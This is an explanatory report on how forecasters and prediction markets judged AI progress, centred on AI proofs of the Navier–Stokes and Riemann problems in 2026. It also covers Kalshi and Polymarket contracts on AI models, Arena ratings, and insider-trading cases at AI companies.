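A famous mathematical problem seems an ideal AI milestone because a proof either works or does not. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven such problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. Grigori Perelman proved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2003. Among the other six, the Navier–Stokes problem is whether the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit after a smooth start. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the pattern of the prime numbers. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. In autumn 2026 AI settled Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis within eleven weeks of each other, far sooner than most forecasters had expected.

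### Two solutions in eleven weeks

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 8, 2026), the company began training an unusually capable model on August 28. Four days later, its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and set the model to work on every one that was still open. Groups of agents, copies of the model that could message each other, tried different approaches. When some of them solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the researchers moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 had a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

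Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents relied heavily on a technique developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The two had shown how to build a breakdown out of infinitely many well-behaved layers, but could not keep the outside force on the fluid smooth, as the prize problem requires.

Anthropic's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis was public months before it succeeded. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove it, but had improved a known result on a related question. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a full proof found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Alpöge's timeline,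 which runs from an OpenAI announcement on October 6 to November 16. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof the day after its release, according to Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026).

### What forecasters had said

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The crowd-forecasting site Metaculus hosted several relevant questions, including *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) and *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, by the member isinlor (2020). Traders bet play money on Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* and real money on a Kalshi contract whose prices and rules appear in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*.

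| Forecast by | Date | Number of people | What had to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | February 2025 | 14 | AI settles a problem independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the result | Median December 2033 |
| Metaculus, same question | November 2025 | 20 | As above | Median June 2035 |
| Manifold | July 2025 | 173 | AI produces the whole argument, with a journal paper or Clay's acceptance | 31% before 2030 |
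| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | 277 | AI solves a problem or substantially assists | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Metaculus, isinlor's question | November 2025 | 230 | AI solves whichever problem falls next | 38% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | 61 | Anyone solves the next problem | Median September 2031 |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | 21 | Anyone solves the Riemann hypothesis | Median December 2059 |
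| Kalshi | June 2026 | – | Clay awards its next prize | 3% before 2027, 13% before 2028, 38% before 2030 |
| Metaculus, separate Riemann question | July 2026 | – | Anyone resolves the Riemann hypothesis | 2040s |
| Metaculus, same Riemann question | Mid-November 2026 | – | As above | About 2035 |

The Metaculus crowd saw an even chance that somebody would solve the next problem by September 2031, and a 38% chance that AI would be the one to solve it. If the forecasters thought AI was as likely to be behind an early solution as a late one, these forecasts imply a 19% chance that AI will solve it by that date, which is close to LEAP's 20%. If they thought AI was more likely to be behind an early solution, the chance could be as high as 38%.

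Experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts in LEAP. The median for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. Individuals disagreed much more than the groups did. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 50% or higher, and another quarter put it at 10% or lower.

LEAP experts who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Those who gave low probabilities tended to ignore or dismiss his statement, and many thought that AI would need an entirely new design. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from having anything serious to say about the problems. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, although a rival company found the proof.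 LEAP's organisers had not chosen the experts for their knowledge of pure mathematics, so few were likely to know how far Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had got.

### What counts as a solution

A contract that required only a computer-checked proof would already have paid out on both problems, but one that required a journal article would not have paid out when the proofs appeared. OpenAI published its own write-up, and Alpöge released a four-page note with nearly 17.4 million lines of Lean (IANS, 2026).

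The prize itself takes longest because the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear first in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must win general acceptance among mathematicians, which the Institute judges at its sole discretion. If the Institute thinks the solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the area, to examine it. The Institute can still decide to award nothing and need not explain why. It may accept a less conventional publication if experts advise that the solution is probably correct, but the two-year wait still applies.

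In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance", but said it expects the journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. The Institute acknowledges that its rules date from a time when formal verification was much less developed, but says their principles remain valid. It had been more guarded about OpenAI's result in September, when its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled.

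If a journal published either proof this month, the Institute could not award a prize before December 2028 without changing its rules. Perelman's award came more than seven years after publication. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize. The Institute could still award it, because it takes no applications, but the two-year waiting period may never begin if nobody submits the proof to a journal.

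LEAP's forecasts depend on these rules too. Superforecaster Dan Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that LEAP's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. Recognition by the end of 2027 would therefore have required publication by the end of 2025. Mayland gave recognition a 2% chance by the end of 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The median expert gave 10% for 2027. If no award comes by the end of 2027, Mayland's Brier score for that date will be 0.02² = 0.0004, and the median expert's will be 0.1² = 0.01. In that case, the experts will have been too optimistic about 2027 under the official wording, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026.

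Kalshi's traders also seem to have given too little weight to the two-year rule. In June 2026 they gave a 13% chance of an award before 2028, although nobody had published an accepted solution to any of the six problems by the end of 2025. A trader could have bet against an award for 87 cents and collected $1 unless the Institute changed its rules, a return of about 15% in eighteen months, before fees.

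The same contract also requires "a positive proof as originally stated", not a disproof. OpenAI showed that the equations can break down, and described this outcome as a disproof. But the Clay Institute's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem counts a proof of breakdown as a solution. Kalshi could therefore argue either way about whether the contract should pay if the prize is awarded for this result. According to Scientific American, some experts may also feel that the problem was solved through a loophole, because OpenAI's proof relies on an outside force. The official problem allows such a force, but many experts had imagined a solution without one.

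Manifold's question leaves even more to interpretation. Its rules bar people from contributing new mathematical insight. Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced" him, so the Riemann proof probably fails this test. Navier–Stokes is harder to judge. OpenAI's researchers chose which ideas to pass between groups of agents, and the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. Manifold would also accept a submission that the Clay Institute had officially accepted, but the Institute does not accept submissions. Under LEAP's much looser "substantially assist" test, five specialists would have to agree that the AI-assisted part was original, important and unlikely to exist without AI. Both results would probably pass.

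### Why the forecasts were late

A few days before Alpöge's announcement, Metaculus still forecast that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved in 2035. Prize formalities cannot explain that date. One possible cause is that many of the forecasts were old. Mowshowitz points out that many people on Metaculus do not update their forecasts, and assumes that a current forecast would have been somewhat earlier. The median can stay the same even when many people update. If 11 of 21 people leave their forecasts at 2045 and the other ten move theirs to 2028, the median stays at 2045.

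But recent forecasts were also wrong. According to Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050 only about a month earlier. By then OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes result and released 722 manuscripts on open problems. Neither neglect nor ignorance of the subject explains Tao's estimate.

The Metaculus dates were less reliable because few people contributed forecasts. Between February and November 2025, the median forecast date for an AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem independently moved a year and a half later, even though AI systems had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July. Only six more people had joined, but they may have been enough to shift the median. LEAP's 277 experts were also cautious, so a larger group on Metaculus would probably have given steadier dates, but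 not much earlier ones.

Secrecy at the laboratories could explain why a forecast failed to move in the final weeks, but it can hardly explain an error of nine years. OpenAI's researchers could see their new model's results while outsiders could not, and Alpöge's timeline ends four days before his announcement. But nobody at OpenAI could have known in July that a model which began training in late August would solve Navier–Stokes in early September. Inside information can also be wrong. The rumour that set off OpenAI's effort came from work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had in fact solved a problem about frictionless fluids.

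A jump in capability explains more. OpenAI described a "step change" in its model's performance, and Claude went from failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the summer to helping prove it in November. The two attempts are not directly comparable, because Alpöge's guidance and an idea published in October helped the later one. Häggström also mentions the suggestion that the problem was easier than everyone thought. Nate Soares, a researcher who warns about the dangers of advanced AI, conceded this but replied that finding far more efficient AI algorithms might then also be easier than expected.

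Which explanation is right matters to forecasters because a more capable model should raise the odds on many problems at once, while an unexpectedly easy problem is little evidence about the next one. The many other results in October favor the explanation that the model was more capable. The forecasters' worst mistake was probably to treat each new result as an isolated success, when together the results were evidence that the rate of progress had changed.

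### Claude's forecast

Claude did worse than the crowd. In an exchange posted by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, it gave the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05% chance of being solved within a window of about 40 days and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". When Claude reviewed the mistake, it identified its most serious error as not treating the question itself as evidence. People rarely ask how likely a 167-year-old problem is to be solved in the next six weeks unless something has happened.

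The size of this effect depends on how much more likely people are to ask the question when somebody has announced a proof or is rumoured to have one. Suppose they are 100 times as likely. The question alone would then raise the probability from 0.05% (odds of 1 to 1,999) to about 5% (odds of 100 to 1,999). The factor of 100 is a guess, but even a factor of 11 would have raised Claude's estimate above the 0.5% that it considered absurdly high.

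Claude had also been sceptical about its own partial result in the summer. Anthropic suggested that Claude might have learned from its training how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are. Such lessons go out of date quickly when models are improving.

One surprise can be strong evidence against a very confident forecast and weak evidence against a moderate one. Suppose someone is 90% sure that Claude's forecast of 0.05% was sound, and thinks the true chance was 5% if it wasn't. After the proof, these two possibilities have weights of 0.9 × 0.0005 = 0.00045 and 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so confidence in Claude's forecast should drop from 90% to about 8%. If another forecaster, also trusted at 90%, had said 20% and the alternative was 50%, the weights would be 0.18 and 0.05, and confidence would fall only to about 78%.

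This calculation would be fair if someone had chosen the question before knowing the answer. But people share forecasts like Claude's because they failed, and don't share the thousands of tiny probabilities given to events that did not happen. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave 0.05% to 2,000 separate events would expect one of them to occur. The same improvement in AI also lay behind many of the successes of 2026, so they are not separate events. They show that most forecasters had underestimated AI in mathematics, but not that the quarter of LEAP's experts who gave 50% or more are better forecasters. Some of those experts may expect rapid progress in everything, as experts in the 2022 tournament seem to have done.

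### The rush into P versus NP

After the Riemann proof, traders may have made the opposite mistake. On Kalshi, the price for a resolution of P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week. The odds went from 1:19 to better than even, which is justified only if the week's news was more than 19 times as likely in a world where somebody resolves the problem before 2028 as in one where nobody does.

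Mowshowitz called the rise an overreaction but said the earlier 5% had been too low. There had already been reason to raise it in October, when first OpenAI and then Anthropic reported AI disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That conjecture goes further than saying that P and NP are different, so P and NP could still be different even though it is false. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, said that computer scientists should put "a little more weight" on the possibility that P equals NP, according to Raw Story. This evidence supports a moderate rise in October better than a tenfold rise in late November.

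Mowshowitz had no strong view on the new price for 2028, but thought the prices for other dates made no sense. With 37 days left before 2027, traders gave a 16% chance of a resolution by then, which he considered too high. He thought the odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low. The prices do fit together badly. If the chance of a proof were the same every day, a 50% chance over the 402 days to the start of 2028 would mean only about 6% in the first 37.

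A higher price for December could still make sense if traders suspected that a laboratory already had a proof and was preparing to announce it. Someone who thought the true chance was 3% could have bet against it for 84 cents and expected 97 cents back on average, a gain of about 15% in five weeks. That is a large return, but the bet is a poor one if the person on the other side knows about an unannounced proof. Patrick McKenzie, a writer on finance and technology, drew attention to the jump but did not trade, partly because he did not think he had better private sources than the buyers.

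HSBC would need to be especially careful with a contract on whether the P versus NP question will be resolved before 2028. If P equals NP and somebody finds a practical algorithm that exploits it, much of the encryption behind banking could fail. But a proof that P does not equal NP, the answer most researchers expect, would also resolve the question, and even a proof that they are equal might not include a usable algorithm. For illustration, if one resolution in ten were a proof that P equals NP, and one in five of those came with a practical algorithm, a price of 50% would mean about a 1% chance of disaster before 2028. Neither fraction can be estimated from the contract's price.

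## Kalshi and Polymarket contracts on AI models

The most heavily traded AI contracts are bets on which company will have the best AI model at the end of the month. According to DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* (2026), Polymarket's version drew $22–36 million a month between December 2025 and February 2026, while contracts on AI milestones typically drew less than $1 million. A new contract pays out every month, so these markets have a track record, which forecasts of distant events lack. But few planners would define "best" the way these contracts do.

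### What traders can bet on

Release contracts pay if a company launches a product by a deadline. Struct's *Will GPT-5 be released by August 15* gives the rules of a 2025 example from Polymarket, on which 1,104 people traded about $1 million. OpenAI had to make GPT-5 available to the general public. An open beta or a waitlist that anyone could join counted, but a closed beta did not. A model named "ChatGPT-5o" would also have counted, but "GPT-4.5" would not. OpenAI launched the model on August 7, as Goldman reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet* (2025). A release date is useful to a customer who is about to choose a supplier, but it depends on commercial decisions as well as technical progress, because a company can hold back a finished model for months.

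Threshold contracts pay if a score reaches a certain level. Under the terms in Kalshi's *AISPIKE*, the exchange checks the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models, at 10 a.m. each day until the deadline. Early in 2026, when the top model had a rating of 1,506, traders saw a 46% chance that some model would reach 1,550 before July. By May they put the chance at only about 4%, according to Prediction Hunt's *AI capability growth before July?* Trading across all the thresholds had totaled just $136,000. The contract on a rating of 1,525 could be bought for 11 cents and sold for 9 cents, so anyone who bought it and immediately resold it lost 18% of their money.

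Kalshi also offers a contract on which company will lead the coding section of the LiveBench benchmark on December 31, 2026. LiveBench's operators regularly rewrite the questions so that models can't memorise the answers. In late August, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), traders gave Anthropic, which was two points ahead, a nearly 60% chance of winning. A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 36.7%. Seven thought the most likely upset was a new OpenAI model specialised for coding. The traders may have put too much weight on the current standings, though nobody can score either forecast until the end of the year.

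The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that the winner would be a company Kalshi had not listed, in which case all nine of Kalshi's contracts would pay nothing. By the panel's estimate, the nine together were worth about 90 cents rather than $1.

### One contract from rules to payout

Polymarket's August 2025 market shows how a price can be wrong even when the rules are clear. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* reproduces the rules. Each of twelve answers had its own yes-or-no contract. The winner would be the company whose model had the highest Arena score at noon Eastern time on August 31, with a setting called "style control" switched off. If two companies tied, the one first in alphabetical order would win, so Google would beat xAI.

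After GPT-5 came out, traders rushed to buy OpenAI's contract, which reached 73 cents in mid-August. Google then regained the lead and held it. On August 31, Google's contract paid $1 and OpenAI's paid nothing, according to Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* Anyone who bet against OpenAI at its peak paid about 27 cents and received $1 roughly two weeks later.

The result alone does not show that the price was wrong, but Raab's *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (2025) provides better evidence. In early August, day trader Foster McCoy noticed that people were misreading a ranking site that seemed to favor GPT-5. He put $4,500 on Google's Gemini in a similar contract and made $10,000 within hours, as other traders came to the same view. Traders could easily have made the mistake of using Arena's default ranking, which has style control on. If that was the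 cause, part of the price reflected a misunderstanding of the rules rather than an opinion about AI.

Kalshi's traders were less excited, and their contract on GPT-5 High, a version of the new model, peaked at 32 cents. If the two peaks coincided, a trader could have bought that contract for 32 cents and bet against OpenAI on Polymarket for 27 cents, a total of 59 cents. Together the two bets would have paid at least $1 unless a different OpenAI model came first. Trades like this normally bring prices closer together, but few people could legally use both sites.

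The Polymarket contract, which has settled, drew $7.5 million in total volume. Sources disagree on how much of that was for Google. Struct's *Will Google have the top AI model on August 31* reports $2 million from 3,554 traders, or about $560 each, while Accrue reports $1.3 million.

Longer contracts would be more useful to a planner. Kubinec (2025) reports in *Prediction markets* that in late December 2025, Polymarket traders gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5 and took first place a day later. By the start of March, the price was 54% for Anthropic and 24% for Google, and Anthropic won. The December price on Google has a Brier score of 0.74² = 0.55. One miss proves little, but it shows how quickly a single release can overturn a three-month forecast.

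Prices on Kalshi's contract for the best model at the end of 2025 also followed the news. When the contract opened in November 2024, traders favored ChatGPT. xAI's Grok rose to 35% for two weeks in March 2025, around the release of Grok 3. Gemini passed 91% shortly after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, but traders had favored it well before then, so they were not reacting only to launches.

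### How Arena picks the best model

Arena, formerly known as Chatbot Arena, shows a user two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. By spring 2026 it had collected more than 5.3 million votes. Its operators turn these into ratings on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the chance that a voter prefers A is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

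Early in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was four points behind Claude Opus 4.6. The rating formula gives Claude a 50.6% chance of winning a vote between them. Someone relying only on direct votes between the two would need about 29,000 to bring the 95% margin of error down to the size of the gap. A business choosing between these models would almost certainly care more about price or reliability, but the four-point gap could decide who received millions of dollars from prediction market contracts.

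The rating thresholds also mark smaller differences than they seem to. A model rated 1,550 would win about 56% of votes against one rated 1,506. Ratings depend on the other models in the comparison, so 1,550 does not represent a fixed level of ability.

Voters can tell whether an answer is clear and pleasant to read, but they are less likely to notice a subtle security flaw in a long program. Longer answers with more formatting also tend to win votes even when the reasoning is no better. Style control corrects for this statistically, but both exchanges specify the ranking without it. Polymarket also offered a second contract for December 2025 that used the corrected ranking, according to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* Two companies could therefore have had the "best" model at the same time.

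Kalshi's main contract uses the same leaderboard, but under its *TOPMODEL* terms the winner is a model rather than a company, and the ranking allows for sampling error. A model ranks first if no other is clearly ahead of it, so several can share first place. Kalshi breaks ties by comparing scores, then vote counts, then release dates. Its contract for the end of 2025 had no such tiebreak. According to Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025*, every model's contract would pay nothing if there was a tie. A trader who was certain that Gemini would have the highest score could still have sensibly refused to pay 95 cents for its contract, because Gemini might have tied for first place.

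In October 2026 the gap between Arena's rankings and AI capability was especially wide. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reported on October 13 that Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model at the end of the month, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%. By then an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and the company had released hundreds of manuscripts on other open problems. The traders may still have been right, because OpenAI had not released the model behind those manuscripts, so the public could not vote for it. But an official who used these odds to judge which company had the most powerful AI would have been badly misled.

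HSBC could learn more from the LiveBench contract if it wanted an AI system to help replace its encryption, because that work involves a lot of programming. The bank would still need to know how well a model handles old banking software, which it could learn by testing the models on its own code.

### Schwarz's audit

Dan Schwarz's audit in Asterisk is the most detailed assessment of how useful these markets are. Schwarz began with about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket and removed those on sport, cryptocurrency prices, weather, entertainment and other subjects he considered never useful. He then used AI tools from FutureSearch, the forecasting company he runs, to sort the remaining 13,500 by possible use. He ended up with 6,797 potentially useful markets, of which 5,703 had already settled.

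| Possible use | Markets | Total volume | Where much of the trading was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks, such as wars and bank failures | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | Geopolitics |
| Planning for policy outcomes | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | A few prominent questions, such as a US government shutdown |
| Interpreting news | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | US interest rates |
| Checking leaders' claims | 184 | $173 million | The Epstein files |
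| Seeing which AI laboratory leads | Some dozens | $25 million | – |

Contracts on AI leadership account for less than half a percent of the money in the table. Schwarz thinks the AI markets could meet a real demand but are too poor in quality to help anyone choose a supplier or a regulation. He particularly criticizes Kalshi's weekly contracts on which AI is best, because they cover too short a period for most decisions and rely on Arena's votes.

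Schwarz's $25 million must cover only some of the contracts on AI leadership, because Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?* lists $29 million for one month on Polymarket alone. The January figure is a poor measure of informed interest. About half of it came from contracts on Meituan and Mistral, neither of which won, while the contract on Google, the winner, drew only $1.7 million. Some of the Meituan and Mistral trades may have come from people making a tiny, nearly certain profit by betting against companies with almost no chance of winning.

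Schwarz measured accuracy at 7, 30 and 90 days before each market settled. Heavier trading was associated with greater accuracy at 90 days, but a monthly AI contract is much shorter than that, so the millions of dollars traded on it are not a reason to trust its price.

The potentially useful markets became more accurate until early 2025 but have not improved since. They may have become slightly less accurate, but the change is too small to distinguish from chance. Median trading volume per market has also fallen, from $81,000 around the 2024 election to $42,000. The later questions may have been harder, so traders may still have been getting better at forecasting.

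Schwarz has an interest in the outcome, because his company sells AI forecasts and he ends by predicting that people will prefer to ask an AI model about the future. This doesn't make the trading figures wrong, but "useful" is a judgment that he and his company's software helped to make. A shipping company, for example, might well have found some of the weather markets he excluded useful.

### What the platforms claim

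Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, calls prediction markets "quintessential truth machines". A Kalshi spokesperson told PYMNTS, for *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football*, that its markets were "extremely efficient" and a source of truth on AI progress. At the time, the market price implied a 58% chance that Gemini would be the best AI at the end of 2025. Gemini did win, but one correct forecast at close to even odds is little evidence that the markets are accurate.

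The claim has better support in politics. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares the exchanges with forecasting models based on opinion polls. Both exchanges were more accurate than every model in the national presidential race, and Kalshi was also more accurate than all of them in the state and Senate races. The markets did worse on which party would control the House of Representatives. A trader who bought one contract a day on the side favored by forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight would have gained 32 cents per dollar at Kalshi's prices and 40 cents at Polymarket's.

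Kalshi's markets on individual House districts were also less accurate. They ran for only six days and attracted little trading, so traders had little to gain by correcting a bad price. Many AI contracts have the same weakness. The good results on the presidency and the states are less independent than they look, because one nationwide polling error can make many state forecasts wrong at once.

Total volume can also hide how thin a typical market is. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of calibration on the two exchanges, finds that politics had the highest median number of trades of any subject on Kalshi, at only 127. Nobody has yet published a comparable test of AI contracts against expert panels on the same questions and dates. The LiveBench contract will provide one small comparison in January.

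### Employees who know the answer

Dozens or hundreds of people at an AI company may know a release date before the public does. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information in connection with Polymarket and similar sites. The finding came from a company investigation, not a court, and OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces much of the Wired report.

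Wired also reported an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, which flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades on events at OpenAI since March 2023. Polymarket's trades appear on a public ledger under pseudonyms, so the analysts could see how old an account was and what else it had traded. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Two days after the board removed Sam Altman in 2023, another new account bet that he would return as chief executive, won more than $16,000, and never traded again.

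These are only suspicions. Someone who searches thousands of accounts for large, well-timed wins will find some that were lucky. A fairer test would count all new accounts that made large bets shortly before such events, including those that lost. Luck is an unlikely explanation for thirteen new accounts on the same side within two days, but they could have belonged to one person, or to outsiders who had noticed a leak.

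On May 27, 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer. According to *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), they allege that Spagnuolo made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket by using Google's annual list of popular searches, before its publication, to bet on which people would rank highest. Spagnuolo allegedly first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar, then changed the bets when internal data showed the singer D4vd in the lead. Google said that the engineer had used a tool available to all employees and had seriously breached its policies.

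The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar contracts, has brought a separate civil case. On September 2, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the criminal charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). The charges remain allegations.

### Do insiders make the forecast better?

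Robin Hanson, the economist whose scoring rule Koch and Ford used, supports letting insiders trade. "You want them trading," he told Fortune, because the purpose of a market is to inform decisions. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* similarly argues that insider trading is bad for the other traders but good for people who only read the prices. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, once praised the site for giving people a financial incentive to reveal information, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*.

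In the Google case, the alleged insider's bets spread information. Allyn (2026) reports in *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* that other traders noticed the account and encouraged each other to copy it, at a time when most of the market gave D4vd almost no chance. This probably made the price more accurate, but only as a forecast of a list that Google was about to publish anyway. The suspicious bets on OpenAI's browser came less than two days before the launch, too late to help a company decide which product to build. An insider has to trade months ahead to help a planner, and few people will tie up their money for that long when they could wait until the week before.

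The harm to other traders can also make the price worse. Suppose a contract has an even chance of paying out and one trader in ten already knows the answer, while the others buy and sell at random. If the answer is yes, the ten insiders in every 100 traders will buy, as will half of the other 90, for a total of 55. If the answer is no, only 45 will buy. A purchase therefore suggests a 55% chance of yes. Anyone offering to sell needs at least 55 cents to avoid losing money on average and, by the same reasoning, anyone offering to buy should pay no more than 45.

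If four traders in ten are insiders, those prices become 70 and 30 cents. An engineer who has no inside information, but has good reason to put the chance at 60%, would buy at 55 cents but not at 70, so the market loses that engineer's opinion. This may not matter when insiders know the answer, because their knowledge is better, but it matters on questions that nobody can answer yet, such as which laboratory will lead in two years, if honest traders have already left the site. Patrick McKenzie showed the same caution on a small scale when he decided not to bet on P versus NP.

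Some estimates suggest that informed traders are winning a lot of money. *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading* (Hong, 2026) reports that Joshua Mitts of Columbia and Moran Ofir of the University of Haifa found a win rate of nearly 70% and profits of $143 million in the trading they studied. The win rate is hard to interpret without the prices the traders paid, since someone who only buys contracts at 90 cents should win nine times in ten and make no profit. The $143 million is better evidence because other traders had to lose that money.

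Employers and governments are harmed in a different way, when prices reveal their secrets. A competitor can learn from a sudden rise in the price of a release contract when to bring forward its own launch. A similar rise in a contract on a military raid could warn the target. Hanson counts the information's value to the public but not its value to the organisation that was keeping it secret.

Insiders may also change the outcome. Polymarket once had a contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, which it settled using maps from the Institute for the Study of War. Hours before the deadline, someone altered the map to show the town in Russian hands, and Polymarket paid the traders who had bet on its capture. The institute said the change was unapproved and dismissed a member of staff. Contracts on AI models create a similar temptation for anyone who can delay a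 launch by a day or organise enough votes to change an Arena ranking.

This last risk is the strongest reason to keep insiders out of public markets on AI, because it makes prices less accurate as well as unfair. A company can learn what its engineers know from an internal market like Google's, where the employer has agreed to the trading and the information stays inside the company.

### American law and the platforms' rules

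Federal officials treat event contracts as a kind of futures contract under the CFTC's authority, while many state officials regard them as gambling and want to apply state law. The Trump administration has sued several states for trying to do so, and in May 2026 the president promised to assert "exclusive authority" for federal regulators. The administration has an interest in the outcome, since the president's eldest son is a paid adviser to Kalshi and his investment firm has a stake in Polymarket. In August, New York City was investigating four prediction market companies over their advertising, according to CBS News' *New York City probing Kalshi, Polymarket and other prediction markets* (2026).

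Americans can trade on Kalshi, which the CFTC regulates. Polymarket closed its US operation in 2022 under a settlement with federal regulators, who said it had no licence to run an exchange. Its main site operates from Panama and is officially closed to Americans. By November 2026 the main site was directing them to a separate American site, as its page *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* shows.

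Using confidential information to trade event contracts can be a crime under federal commodities law, but the courts are still working out how far that law extends. Spagnuolo is an Italian citizen living in Switzerland, and lawyers at Akin argue in Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* that his case may clarify whether American agencies can police foreign trading. The claim that Spagnuolo was just gambling also matters to other traders, because it resembles the states' argument that these contracts are not financial products.

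The soldier accused of betting on the raid in Venezuela has pleaded not guilty. In October the judge was considering whether the bet was insider trading (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). The court had set the trial for December (Law360, *Soldier's Maduro Raid Betting Case Set For December Trial*).

Both exchanges now ban insider trading. Polymarket rewrote its rules in 2026 to exclude anyone who might hold confidential information about an event or be able to influence it. Kalshi checks every customer's identity, reports its trades to the CFTC each day and refers suspicious cases to the authorities. Its head of enforcement told ABC News that it opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and more than that in the first three months of 2026 (*'Survival is at stake'*, 2026). Kalshi's terms for the best-model contract also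 set an "accountability level" of $25,000 per trader on each model. On such exchanges, an accountability level is usually the point at which a trader can expect questions rather than a strict limit.

Insider trading rules are harder to enforce for AI contracts than for election contracts. Kalshi can check its customers against public lists of campaign staff, but AI companies don't publish lists of everyone who knows a launch date. Employers therefore do much of the enforcement, and OpenAI's dismissal of its employee may deter others more than an exchange's rules do.

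The exchanges also have considerable power over what counts as the outcome. Kalshi's staff decide how to settle its contracts. Polymarket leaves disputes to a vote among holders of the cryptocurrency UMA, and voters on the losing side forfeit money to the winners. This penalty usually encourages holders to vote for the truth, because they expect others to do the same, but it can also lead them to follow whatever Polymarket recommends.

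Kalshi can use its discretion when its rules do not cover an event. In a case described in Steptoe's *It's Not on the House*, Kalshi froze trading and paid 26 cents on each "yes" contract and 74 cents on each "no", the last prices before the freeze. One trader complained to the CFTC. A forecast settled this way cannot be scored in the usual way, because the outcome is neither 1 nor 0. Contracts that depend on a vague idea, such as whether a company has achieved AGI, are especially likely to need such decisions.

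## Long-range forecasts of artificial general intelligence

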